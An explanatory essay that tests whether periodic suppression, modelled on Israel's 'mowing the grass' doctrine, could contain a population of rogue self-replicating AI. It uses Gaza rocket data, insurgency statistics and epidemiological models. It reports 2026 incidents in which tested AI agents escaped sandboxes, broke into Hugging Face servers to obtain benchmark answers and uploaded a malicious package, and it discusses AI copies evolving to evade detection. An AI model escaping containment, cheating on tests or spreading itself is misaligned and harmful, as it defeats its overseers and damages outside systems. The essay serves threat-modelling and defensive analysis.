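# Periodic suppression of rogue AI and the assumption that the adversary does not improve

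## What is a degradation strategy, and what does it assume about the adversary?

A degradation strategy is the repeated use of force or policing to keep an adversary's capability tolerable, without expecting to eliminate the adversary. Governments have mostly used it against militant groups and organised crime, which are too deeply rooted to destroy without unacceptable losses or expense but weak enough to beat in any one encounter. In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside computers during tests. This gave the strategy a possible new target in rogue AI, meaning AI systems that run and spread with no human in control. Defenders who could not find every copy might settle for periodically shutting down the ones they found. Whether that would be enough depends on how much the adversary can recover and improve between rounds of suppression.

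### Mowing the grass

The best-documented statement of the doctrine is Inbar and Shamir's *'Mowing the Grass'* (2014), which describes how Israel has used force against hostile non-state groups in this century. Their premise is that Israel faces a conflict it can neither win nor settle for the foreseeable future. They argue that military operations cannot deliver a political solution in such a conflict and should not be planned as if they could. Force serves the more limited aims of debilitating the enemy's capabilities and gaining some quiet along the borders.

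Israel shows much restraint under attack, then strikes hard at the group's capabilities, hoping that the occasional large operation will also deter the group for a while. A period of quiet follows, the group rebuilds, and eventually Israel strikes again. The institute's summary of the study, *Mowing the Grass* (2013), lists the four operations it covers: Defensive Shield in the West Bank in 2002, the Second Lebanon War against Hezbollah in 2006, and two campaigns in Gaza, Cast Lead in 2008–2009 and Pillar of Defense in 2012. Each operation is a round, meaning one episode of suppression. The interval, T, is the time between two rounds, and it was nearly four years between the two Gaza campaigns.

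Inbar and Shamir thought this strategy differed substantively from Western strategic thinking of the time, much of which centred on counterinsurgency and its hope of winning over a population. Western practice was closer to the strategy. American drone strikes and raids killed commanders and bomb-makers in al-Qaeda and its affiliates year after year, often with no prospect of final victory. Police do something similar when they arrest traffickers and seize drugs without expecting to end the drug trade.

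A round can therefore gain time for the defender by destroying things the adversary needs, and it may also do so by frightening the adversary's leaders into holding back. Such deterrence requires leaders who have something to lose and can restrain their own side. It is far from clear that a scattered population of AI systems would have such leaders, so a defender using the strategy against AI would be safer counting only on the destruction.

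### The static-capability assumption

Destruction keeps an adversary weak only under certain conditions, which practitioners seldom state. Together, these conditions may be called the static-capability assumption, the premise that an adversary's capability stays within known bounds between rounds and that each round reduces it. The assumption has three parts, and any one can fail while the other two hold.

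The strategy requires the adversary to grow slowly between rounds. A militia needs months or years to recruit and train fighters, dig tunnels, and build or smuggle in rockets. The defender can therefore wait a long time between operations, and usually wants to, because operations take lives, cost money and use up diplomatic goodwill. Israeli doctrine includes restraint. Politics sets much of the timing, which is harmless only while the adversary grows slowly enough for the defender to wait.

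Each round of strikes also has to undo the adversary's growth since the last one. Strikes are good at removing stockpiles, workshops and commanders, but much worse at removing knowledge. If a raid flattens a rocket workshop, any engineer who survives still knows how to build rockets and may have learned where not to put the next workshop. An adversary that gains ten units of capability in each interval and loses eight in each round ends every cycle two units stronger, even though each operation was a success when judged on its own.

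Finally, the strategy requires a limit on how strong the adversary can become. Hamas and Hezbollah have had limited territory, money and manpower, and depend on outside patrons for their better weapons. A defender who waits too long will therefore face a harder fight, but can still expect to survive it. Without such a limit, waiting too long even once could leave the defender facing an opponent that no later round can push back.

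The bounds also have to be "known" because the defender must observe the adversary well enough to tell when the next round of suppression is due. If the adversary's capability grows unobserved, the schedule fails even if the growth would have been manageable had it been measured.

Inbar and Shamir need not be assuming that the adversary does not improve. They describe force as a way to wear down an enemy's capabilities and gain periods of quiet, and one can accept that while expecting the enemy to come back better armed each time.

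A defender who plans to strike again in four years implicitly assumes that it will still be able to. The strategy can work against an improving adversary if the defender improves as fast, since what matters is the gap between them. Gaza's rocket arsenal, for example, grew between operations, yet the operations continued. The question is therefore whether the adversary improves faster than the defender can match and the strikes can cut back. For AI, that rate needs to be established.

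### What a rogue AI population would be

Planning of this kind developed around human opponents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes existing security doctrines as covering states and human groups but not a self-directed AI with the speed, reach and scale of software.

A rogue AI population consists of copies of AI systems that run, obtain computing power and replicate without any human in control of them. To make a working copy of itself, a system has to reproduce its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its application code and the software environment in which both run on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as doing this without human supervision. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating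 without access to a datacenter* that an AI worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer unaided) could download the weights from a public site each time it reached a new machine instead of carrying them, so a defender would have to find something much smaller than a model.

People might start such a population on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that humans deploy from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, which helps assign blame. For suppression, whether anyone still controls the AI matters more than how it started. While a criminal directs a worm, it is the criminal's tool, and police can stop it by arresting the criminal. It becomes a rogue population once its maker can no longer recall it.

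A rogue AI population can be described by its size, meaning how many copies run and on how much hardware, and its capability, meaning what each copy can do. When a militant group loses members, it also loses capability, because skills die with the people who have them. But if defenders wipe 99 out of 100 copies of an AI, the survivor has the same weights as before and can do everything the others could, unless some of them had learned things they never passed on. Shutting down servers and cleaning infected devices therefore reduces the population's size but does not, by itself, make the remaining copies less capable.

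A large enough reduction in numbers can hold back capability for a time, because a large model needs powerful hardware. If a round of suppression took away every suitable machine, the population would still have the weights but could not run them, or could run them only very slowly. Fewer machines also mean less parallel work and less computing power for further training. But the population keeps the capability it had and can use it again once it finds new machines.

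### Where things stand in December 2026

Nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue population, but AI agents under test carried out a series of break-ins in 2026. The most serious began at OpenAI, which was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one on a benchmark of software exploitation. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. They used exposed credentials and further security flaws to run code on dozens of its servers, and gained full administrative control of one.

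It lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The same article covers four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which someone had mistakenly left the models under test connected to the internet. In one, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, also lists models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

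Several specialists object to calling any of this rogue behaviour. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, blamed the extremely lax security of the test environments. They have a point about motive, since humans had set the goals, but a defender clearing intruders off a network faces much the same job wherever the goal came from. The stronger reason not to use the word "population" is that, as far as anyone has reported, the models themselves never left their developers' possession.

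*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It describes four kinds of event: breaking into a system, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration from the inside. Break-ins and breakouts have happened. Full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October, though he thought they might not be far off.

Criminals have also used attack agents. On 16 November Google's threat researchers described a tool called exploit_agent, which they had found on a server left open to the internet. The Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* explains that the tool compares the code of common web software before and after each security patch to identify the flaw that was fixed, then writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not yet updated. Its targets included French media and education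 sites. Although the tool is autonomous, it falls outside the definition of a rogue population because people built it and, according to its Russian-language configuration file, the operator must enter their own access keys. The technology outages that hit American companies and air traffic in November also fall outside the definition, since officials and the firms involved reported no evidence of malicious activity, according to IBTimes UK.

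It is uncertain how long this will remain true. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape control, and that they could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Part of that judgement soon became outdated. An agent that breaks into a machine has no identity check to pass, and by October Zhou and Freeman had seen models replicate from end to end in simplified tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was arguing for slower AI development, forecast in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. However, the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its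 evaluations, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, even as models' measured ability to do it rose. A population of rogue agents that was good at hiding would not appear in public reports.

### Three ways to improve

If a rogue population established itself, it could become more capable between rounds of suppression by learning with the model it already has, fine-tuning that model, or switching to a stronger one.

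Copies of a rogue AI learn through changes to their scaffolding, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions) that lets it act over many steps, rather than changes to their weights. For example, one copy might find a way into a brand of router, write down the method, and send the file to the rest. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) reported in June that researchers had built a prototype worm that learns as it spreads. Because such notes are tiny and easy to duplicate, a round of suppression would have to reach every copy of the notes to undo what the population had learned.

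Suppression rounds may themselves make the problem worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication combined with adaptation creates evolutionary pressure, in which copies that better evade detection or resist interference displace the others. Periodic suppression would supply much of that pressure. Selection would have no effect on identical copies, but among copies with different notes, tools or weights, the survivors of each round would tend to be those that the defender's methods are worst at finding.

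Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It changes the model's weights, takes far less computing power than training a new model, and can build in a skill that the model's notes could only describe. It still requires some computing power, suitable data and technical competence, and a hunted population might be short of all three. But once one copy has succeeded, the others can gain the same skill by copying the new weights file.

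The remaining route is to adopt or enlist a stronger model. A population might replace its model with a better open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. Or it might enlist a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time and usually closed, by buying or stealing access through the developer's service without ever holding the weights. Either way, capability could jump in a single step, and the size of the jump would depend on what AI companies had achieved in the meantime. The idea of a ceiling looks weakest here because rounds against the population don't slow those companies down, so an interval that was short enough for one year's models may be too long for the next year's.

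## Have human militant groups stayed static between rounds?

Gaza is the natural place to test the assumption that the adversary does not improve. Israel fought four large rounds there between 2008 and 2021, mainly against Hamas, and its agencies counted the rockets fired in each. Hamas improved between rounds, but slowly. Until October 2023 Israel could keep its own losses low, though the fighting killed far more Palestinians.

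### Gaza's rockets from 2008 to 2021

Hamas fired its first rocket at Israel in April 2001. The early models ran partly on molten sugar, flew a few miles and often came down inside Gaza, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021). Twenty years later Hamas had a rocket with a range of 250 km.

| Round | Length | Rockets fired | Farthest reach | Time to next round |
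|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 23 days | about 660 | about 40 km | nearly 4 years |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | about 75 km | 19 months |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 7 weeks | 3,400 to 3,900 | about 100 km | nearly 7 years |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 days | over 4,000 | 250 km | 2 years 5 months |

*The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (Armstrong, 2018) collects the public counts for the first three rounds. The higher figure for 2014 comes from *Rocket fire from Gaza and ceasefire violations after Operation Cast Lead*, by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and most of the ranges come from *The Threat of Rockets from the Gaza Strip*, by ITIC, an Israeli research centre. Nearly all the counts come from Israel's military or security service, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

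Israeli operations destroyed 1,200 rockets in 2008–09, 980 in 2012 and more than 3,000 in 2014, according to Armstrong in The Strategy Bridge's *Are Israeli Operations Against Gaza Rockets Productive?*. Medium-range rockets were among the most important targets, and early attacks on them in 2012 worked well enough that militants fired few of them afterwards, according to The Washington Institute's *Rockets Versus Missiles in the Second Gaza War*.

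But Hamas rebuilt its rocket stocks within four years of the largest of the first three rounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hamas unveils bigger, better rocket arsenal against Israel* put the arsenal at about 10,000 in July 2014. Subtracting what militants fired that summer and what Israel destroyed leaves perhaps a third. By 2018, The Strategy Bridge put the arsenal at over 10,000 again.

These estimates are rough and conflicting. An Israeli general cited by ITIC estimated that Gaza's groups had doubled their rocket arsenal between 2012 and 2014, while The Christian Science Monitor thought it had barely grown. Before the 2021 war, the Israeli military estimated that Hamas had 7,000 rockets. The evidence that the stockpile kept growing is therefore weak, but the evidence that the rockets and their crews improved is much better.

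Part of that improvement came from the blockade, which pushed Hamas to learn to build rockets instead of importing them. For years Iranian and Syrian rockets travelled by ship to Sudan, by truck across Egypt and through tunnels into Gaza. After Egypt shut hundreds of tunnels from 2013 on, workshops in Gaza expanded. The Los Angeles Times describes engineers mixing propellant from fertiliser, making rocket bodies out of old water pipes and taking explosives from unexploded Israeli missiles. Iran's help shifted towards blueprints, motor tests and advice.

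The crews also learned to work under fire. Armstrong found that airstrikes alone did not significantly reduce the daily rate of fire in any of the first three operations, and that only ground troops did. In 2014 the rate was twice as steady under airstrikes as it had been before, perhaps because of the tunnels. During the 2021 war, he reported in The Conversation (*Gaza's enhanced rocket technology challenges Israel's defences*) that militants had fired 470 rockets in the first 24 hours, compared with a highest daily total of 316 in 2012 and 192 in 2014. Crews could now launch up to 137 within five minutes. About half of the rockets that reached Israel threatened populated areas, up from 18% in 2014. But the rockets were less reliable than before, and about 15% failed at launch.

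Israel improved its defenses over the same years. It first deployed Iron Dome, its system for shooting down short-range rockets, in 2011, and it built shelters and better warning systems. The number of rockets that reached Israel for each civilian they killed is a crude measure of the gap between the two sides. By Armstrong's figures, it was 204 in 2008, 270 in 2012 and 1,429 in 2014, then 206 in the first four days of the 2021 war. By this measure, Israel's lead widened for six years but was back to about its 2008 level in 2021. Deaths were few in every round, so the ratio is noisy, and four days is a short sample.

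Airstrikes and ground assaults limited the damage less than one would expect from the doctrine. Armstrong estimated that destroying 3,000 rockets in 2014 spared Israeli civilians two deaths and 84 injuries, because interceptors and shelters would have protected people from most of those rockets anyway. Without any of its countermeasures, Israel might have had over 50 times as many rocket casualties that summer.

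### October 2023

The years after the 2014 war looked like a success for Israel. Only 30 rockets landed there between the end of the war and mid-December 2016, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Armstrong noted in 2018 that Hamas seemed deterred from firing rockets, but not from building them. Anyone who judged Hamas only by its attacks would have missed that it was still building rockets.

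On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Two weeks later Eitan Shamir, who had helped formulate the doctrine, declared it over in BESA Center's *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023) and argued that Israel would have to uproot Hamas from Gaza.

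Some analysts think the strategy failed because Hamas's capability had grown. One of them told War on the Rocks that the attack was the next step in a long cycle. Israel strengthened its defences on the surface, so Hamas dug tunnels. When Israel targeted the tunnels, Hamas fired more rockets. When Iron Dome countered the rockets, Hamas spent years preparing an attack that would defeat both Iron Dome and the new border wall. The Israeli army's own inquiry lends this some support. After the May 2021 round, officers believed they had deterred Hamas and countered its tunnelling. The inquiry concluded that Hamas had in fact gained confidence and operational capability, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

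Others blame misjudged intentions and poor warning. Israel learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018, but its domestic security agency, Shin Bet, did not consider it a realistic threat, Michigan Public (2025) reported from the agency's inquiry. Military intelligence obtained attack plans in 2022 and also dismissed them as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Israel's army was still far stronger than Hamas and could probably have stopped most of the attack if it had taken the plans seriously and manned the border accordingly.

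The two explanations overlap. An officer who calls a plan unrealistic is judging what the enemy can do as well as what it wants. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports that the army's investigators found both misjudged intentions and underestimated capabilities. Hamas needed only to improve by more than Israel had noticed, not to catch up with Israel. The part of the assumption that failed most clearly was that Israel knew the limits of Hamas's capability.

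### Do attacks speed up elsewhere?

Gaza is a single case, so it helps to look at studies that cover many groups. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, an early version of work that later appeared in *Science*, examined deaths among coalition troops in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, both up to the summer of 2010. They went province by province, marked each day on which insurgents killed at least one soldier, and measured the gaps between those days. To the gaps they fitted a progress curve, a formula long in use for how factory workers get faster with practice:

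t_n = t_1 · n^(−b)

Here t_1 is the gap between the first two fatal days, t_n is the nth gap, and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. Suppose the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5. The fourth gap is then 100 divided by the square root of 4, or 50 days, the 25th is 20 days, and the 100th is 10 days. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative, they lengthen, as an army wants them to.

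The fitted values of b scattered widely around 0.5. Johnson and colleagues explain this as a race in which both sides adapt. In their model, a coin toss moves the insurgents' lead up or down one step on each fatal day, so after n fatal days the lead has typically moved √n steps from where it started. If fatal days come at a rate proportional to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as 1/√n, which gives b = 0.5. An army that never adapted would face a b of 1 or more, and one that immediately matched every insurgent move would keep b at zero.

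The curve describes only places where insurgents killed often enough to leave data. Half of Iraq's 18 provinces did not qualify, and Johnson and colleagues think the army was mostly ahead there. In the provinces that did qualify, the gaps began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, so a defender that adapts well enough can reverse the acceleration.

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) examines whole groups, using data on 10,335 attacks by 910 groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, but had fallen to 35 days by the 12th and 21 days after the 25th. This is close to the rate of decline in the worked example, with an exponent b near 0.5. The full statistical model, which accounts for the wide spread of delays and for the database's inability to record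 gaps shorter than a day, gives an exponent of 1.0.

They attribute the acceleration to size rather than skill. Each cell still takes as long to plan an attack, but attacks attract recruits, recruits form new cells, and the cells work in parallel. To check this, they compared the attack records of 80 groups with experts' estimates of their size, and found that larger groups did attack at shorter intervals. When they revised the paper, they also criticised the race model because nobody had specified which real events change the insurgents' lead. That criticism is fair, and their own account is easier to test. If it is right, most groups become more dangerous by growing, with little change in what each cell can do, though Gaza's rocket crews both grew in number and became more capable.

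### Is there a ceiling?

Clauset and Gleditsch found that militant groups' attacks did not become deadlier with experience, though they had expected at least some increase. An increase would have meant that each round of suppression faced deadlier attacks than the last. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average. Deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed an average of 5.1, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Experienced groups kill more people in total because they attack more often.

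This is only partly reassuring for a defender. The average is limited to some extent, but the death toll of a single attack is not. Most attacks kill few if any people, while a rare few kill hundreds or thousands, and an attack by a small new group is as likely to be one of those as an attack by a large old one. Keeping a group small reduces the chance of a disaster by reducing the number of attacks, but it doesn't make any one attack less dangerous. A run of minor attacks also doesn't limit how deadly the next one can be.

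*Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) qualifies the finding on severity. It covers the smaller attacks that 68 groups carried out between days on which they killed 21 or more people. Attacks became more frequent before a very deadly one, and deaths per attack rose after an initial dip. The rise was slight, however. In the main model, the expected toll drops by about a third of a death and then climbs back to roughly where it started, a change that few defenders could use as a warning.

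The ceiling may also depend on the kind of adversary. During the 2026 war with Iran, Mona Yacoubian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued against periodic strikes there in *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran*. Iran has more than 90 million people and 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. She expected it to keep enough drones and missiles to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a tactic it had adapted from the Houthis in Yemen, no matter how badly strikes degraded its forces. Every round would therefore invite costly retaliation and give Iran's leaders more reason to build a nuclear weapon, which they might see as their best hope of deterring the next round.

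Her argument is a forecast, but it identifies how suppression could defeat itself, by pushing an adversary towards the one capability that would make further suppression too dangerous. Inbar and Shamir had seen part of this problem. They treated Iran as a separate case and warned that their strategy might become outdated if non-state groups acquired the features of a state or more powerful capabilities.

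### Drug traffickers

Organised crime gives a longer record of what survives a successful round of suppression. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), the political scientist Michael Kenney traced how Colombian cocaine traffickers and the agencies pursuing them learned from each other. The authorities had broken the Medellín cartel by the end of 1993 and arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel in 1995, but cocaine kept flowing. The trade passed to many smaller groups that were harder to find, partly because each handled only a piece of the business and knew little about the rest.

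Traffickers changed their routes and communications after a loss, and the agencies revised their methods in reply, a process Kenney called competitive adaptation. The traffickers could often adapt faster because they had fewer rules to follow and fewer superiors to ask. Arrests also tended to remove the careless first, which left the trade to people who were better at avoiding arrest. Destroying the cartels was an achievement, but it did not undo what traffickers as a group had learned.

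### What kept growth slow

Of the three parts of the static-capability assumption, slow growth held up best. In Clauset and Gleditsch's data, groups that reached a 12th attack took a median of 4.4 years from their first, and only 23% of groups carried out more than ten. Hamas needed more than 12 years to go from rockets with a 40 km range to one with a 250 km range. In Wilson Center's *Iran Transfers Rockets to Palestinian Groups*, the missile analyst Fabian Hinz judged that even the longest-range rocket had little military value because it was so inaccurate. As of 2021, neither Hamas nor its ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad had shown a precision-guided rocket.

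Several things held these groups back, though a shortage of recruits was not always one of them. In July 2024, after nine months of war, the Israeli institute INSS (2024) saw no shortage of young men in Gaza for Hamas to recruit. It expected Hamas to rebuild very quickly once Israel withdrew, though not immediately to its October 2023 strength. But recruits need training, and physical work takes time. A tunnel that Israel uncovered in October 2013, with electric lights and a rail for a small cart, had taken at least a year to build.

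Weapons and their parts had to cross borders that hostile navies and armies were watching. In March 2014 the Israeli navy seized a ship carrying long-range rockets for Gaza, and in 2016 Sudan cut its ties with Iran, which made the old supply route even harder to use. Most of the money came from outside, and the US State Department put Iran's support for Palestinian armed groups at $100 million a year. Inbar and Shamir were counting on such limits when they argued in The Jerusalem Post during the 2014 war that destroying what is hard and expensive to rebuild brings calm. They added that Hamas's isolation at the time would slow rebuilding.

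Israel also targeted skilled people between rounds because they are among the hardest losses to replace. Ben Reiff, writing as a student at the London School of Economics in 2018, mentions the killing of a Hamas engineer in Malaysia, which many people blamed on Israel's Mossad. Such killings can set a group back because, as Kenney argued in later work, militants learn bomb-making poorly from written instructions and need practice and, preferably, a teacher.

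These limits all come from depending on people and physical goods. Clauset and Gleditsch concluded that terrorism cannot be mass-produced, because someone has to conceive and plan each attack around a particular target. They thought this would probably hold even for cyber-terrorism, unless general artificial intelligence advanced.

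## When can periodic suppression hold down an adversary that grows?

Militant groups grew slowly enough that governments could wait years between rounds. Against a faster-growing adversary, the longest safe wait depends on the doubling time (D), which is how long the population takes to double if left alone, and the survival fraction (s), which is the share still running after a round. Nobody knows either figure for a rogue AI population, so the AI examples below use illustrative numbers.

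### How long a defender can wait

Suppose 1,000 copies are still running after a round and the population doubles every week. There will be 2,000 copies after one week and 4,000 after two. Over an interval T, numbers multiply by 2^(T/D). The next round leaves a fraction s of them, so over the whole cycle the population multiplies by

s · 2^(T/D)

Numbers do not rise from cycle to cycle as long as this product is at most 1. The longest safe interval, T*, is the one that makes it exactly 1:

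T* = D · log2(1/s)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that one round undoes. A round that removes 90% of the copies undoes 3.3 doublings, so a population that doubles every seven days needs about 23 days to recover.

| Survival fraction (s) | Share removed | Doublings undone | Longest safe interval if D = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 3.3 | about 23 days |
| 0.2 | 80% | 2.3 | about 16 days |
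| 0.4 | 60% | 1.3 | about 9 days |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.3 | about 2 days |

If the adversary halves its doubling time, the defender can wait only half as long between clean-ups. Removing 99% of copies instead of 90% leaves a tenth as many survivors but only doubles the wait, from 23 days to 47.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that the population stays at a tolerable size. At s = 0.1 and the longest safe interval, the population grows from 1,000 to 10,000 before every round, so the defender must be able to tolerate 10,000. On a 14-day schedule, it would peak at 4,000 and end the cycle at 400.

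Trachoma, a bacterial eye infection that can blind people, is a measured example from public health. The World Health Organization recommends treating whole communities with antibiotics at intervals. Its stated goal was to control the infection without eliminating it, according to *A rationale for continuing mass antibiotic distributions for trachoma* (Ray, Porco and colleagues, 2007). Ray, Porco and colleagues fitted a model to 16 badly affected Ethiopian villages. On their estimates, a small outbreak doubles about every 26 weeks and each round of treatment cures 90% of infections, so the formula gives a longest safe interval of about 85 weeks. The programme treated people every 26 weeks, well within that limit.

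Lakew, House and colleagues (2009), in *Reduction and Return of Infectious Trachoma in Severely Affected Communities in Ethiopia*, found that four rounds of treatment cut infection among children aged one to five from 63.5% to 2.6%. Treatment then stopped, and 18 months after the 2.6% reading the rate had risen to 25.2%.

The formula alone would have predicted about 0.1% after four rounds, so something else probably contributed to the infection's return. Lakew and colleagues could not tell whether it had survived in people they did not test or had arrived from neighbouring areas. Clean results also did not reliably show that a village would stay clean. On 21 visits they found no infected children in a village, but on 10 of the 21 follow-up visits they found infection there again. One village tested clean five times in a row before the infection reappeared.

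### When survivors get better at surviving

Lakew and colleagues did not report that the bacteria became harder to kill during the programme, though they list resistance among the worries about treating people indefinitely. A rogue AI population might become harder to kill quite quickly. Suppose s starts at 0.1 and doubles every six months. Each time s doubles, a round undoes one fewer doubling of the population, so the longest safe interval shrinks by D. With D still at seven days, the interval falls from 23 days to 16 after six months, 9 after a year and 2 after 18 months.

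A defender on a fixed 14-day schedule therefore starts with nine days to spare and fails after about eight months, when s passes 0.25. After about 20 months s reaches 1, so rounds remove nothing and no schedule works. These dates depend entirely on the assumed rates.

The defender might not notice when suppression fails. After a year, each round would still remove 60% of the copies, which could be reported as a success. But the population would be growing by 60% per fortnight, and 20 weeks at that rate would multiply it by 110.

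The survival fraction can also rise even if no copy learns anything. Suppose that 10 of the original 1,000 copies happen to be out of the defender's reach, and each round removes 90% of the rest. Both groups double every week, and the defender carries out a round every 14 days.

| After round | Reachable copies | Unreachable copies | Total | Survival fraction the defender measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
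| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 396 | 40 | 436 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 158 | 160 | 318 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 63 | 640 | 703 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 25 | 2,560 | 2,585 | 0.92 |

The first two rounds appear to succeed, but by the fourth, almost all the remaining copies are ones that the strikes miss. An average survival fraction is therefore a poor basis for scheduling strikes, and a defender would do better to find out where the survivors were and why the strikes missed them.

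Cancer doctors have the same difficulty with drug-resistant cells. *Persistence of n-Species Lotka–Volterra Models with Periodic Pulses* (Courcelle, MacDonald and Patel, 2026) models a tumour in which sensitive and resistant cells compete while chemotherapy arrives at regular intervals. For some doses and timings, treatment eliminates the sensitive cells and the resistant ones take over. A more moderate plan that keeps both kinds alive may then be preferable, because the sensitive cells hold the resistant ones back. The result depends on how much resistance slows growth. When resistant cells grew half as fast as sensitive ones, most of the treatment plans in the model eliminated the resistant cells.

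Evasion might have a similar drawback for AI. A copy that hides by using little computing power and seldom contacting other copies will probably spread slowly. But unlike the cells in the model, which cannot pass their resistance to other cells, an AI copy that finds a good hiding place can tell the others about it. That would make it risky to leave easy targets alive to crowd out the difficult ones.

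### When a round comes too late

How much harm a late round does depends on whether anything else limits the population. Courcelle and colleagues also analyse a single population with a ceiling, one whose growth slows as it fills the space available to it. The condition for driving it towards extinction is the same as before, s · 2^(T/D) below 1, with D now the doubling time when numbers are small. If the defender fails to meet the condition, the population settles into a repeating cycle. From Courcelle and colleagues' result for the area under that cycle, the average level works out as

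average level = ceiling × (1 − T*/T)

In the first row of the earlier table, T* is about 23 days. If the defender strikes only every 30 days, the population settles at an average of about 22% of its ceiling. Without a ceiling, the same schedule lets the population nearly double every cycle, so after ten cycles, or 300 days, it is about 800 times its original size.

This is why periodic suppression can tolerate delays when the adversary's size has a ceiling. A defender who is somewhat late every time suffers a fixed amount of harm, and can correct the schedule later. Gaza's armed groups had such a ceiling. A rogue AI population has one too, because only a finite number of computers can run a given model, and intruders can get into only some of those. But a ceiling helps only if the defender can tolerate an adversary that reaches a good fraction of it. If the ceiling were ten million machines,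 22% of it would be over two million. The ceiling could also rise, as computing power spreads or as better intruders get into machines that used to be safe.

The opposite of a ceiling is a threshold above which growth speeds up or suppression stops working. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show how cooperation among AI agents could create one. In their model, N agents jointly try to break into more computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost during each attempt, which takes time τ. The population then changes at the rate

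τ · dN/dt = N · [κ · p(N) − μ]

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks when p(N) is below it. If the agents worked alone, their chance of success would not depend on how many there were, so the population's size would not determine whether it grew. When they pool their discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often. A small group can then die out under conditions in which a larger one would grow, even if the individual agents are equally capable. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses, so they die out. A population of more than about 463 grows.

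If a round of suppression pushes the number of agents below the threshold, the survivors dwindle without further action. Above the threshold, growth accelerates as numbers rise, so D is no longer constant and a delay does more harm than the simple formula suggests. The threshold is also very sensitive to the agents' success rate and losses. Crawley and Tanaka's formula would put it at about 90 agents if the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, and at about 2,900 if the success rate stayed at 10% but defenders raised the losses by a quarter.

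Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that current systems are near such a threshold. The trachoma programme is a reason for some caution about the hope that an adversary pushed low enough might never recover. Infection in the Ethiopian villages fell to 2.6% and still returned, though some researchers had thought, for much the same reason as in this model, that infection pushed low enough might never do so.

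### The risk of a missed round

If a single failure is enough to let the adversary over the threshold, the risk accumulates with each round. With a 2% chance of failure per round, the chance of at least one failure in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To keep it under 5%, the defender would have to fail less than about once in a thousand rounds. Gaza's four large rounds began a few years apart, and at that rate 50 rounds would take nearly two centuries. They would take less than two years at 14-day intervals, and little more than three months at two-day intervals. If the adversary forces the defender to strike more often, a failure is therefore likely to come sooner.

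A single miss does not necessarily let the adversary cross the threshold, however. On the 14-day schedule, with D at seven days and s at 0.1, numbers peak at 4,000. If the defender misses one round, numbers reach 16,000 before the next round cuts them to 1,600. One more normal cycle brings them down to 640. If the threshold is 50,000, crossing it takes two misses in a row, or four or more close together. The chance of either happening in 50 rounds is about 2%, compared with 64% for at least one miss. Striking well before the longest safe interval therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if most of the extra rounds seem unnecessary.

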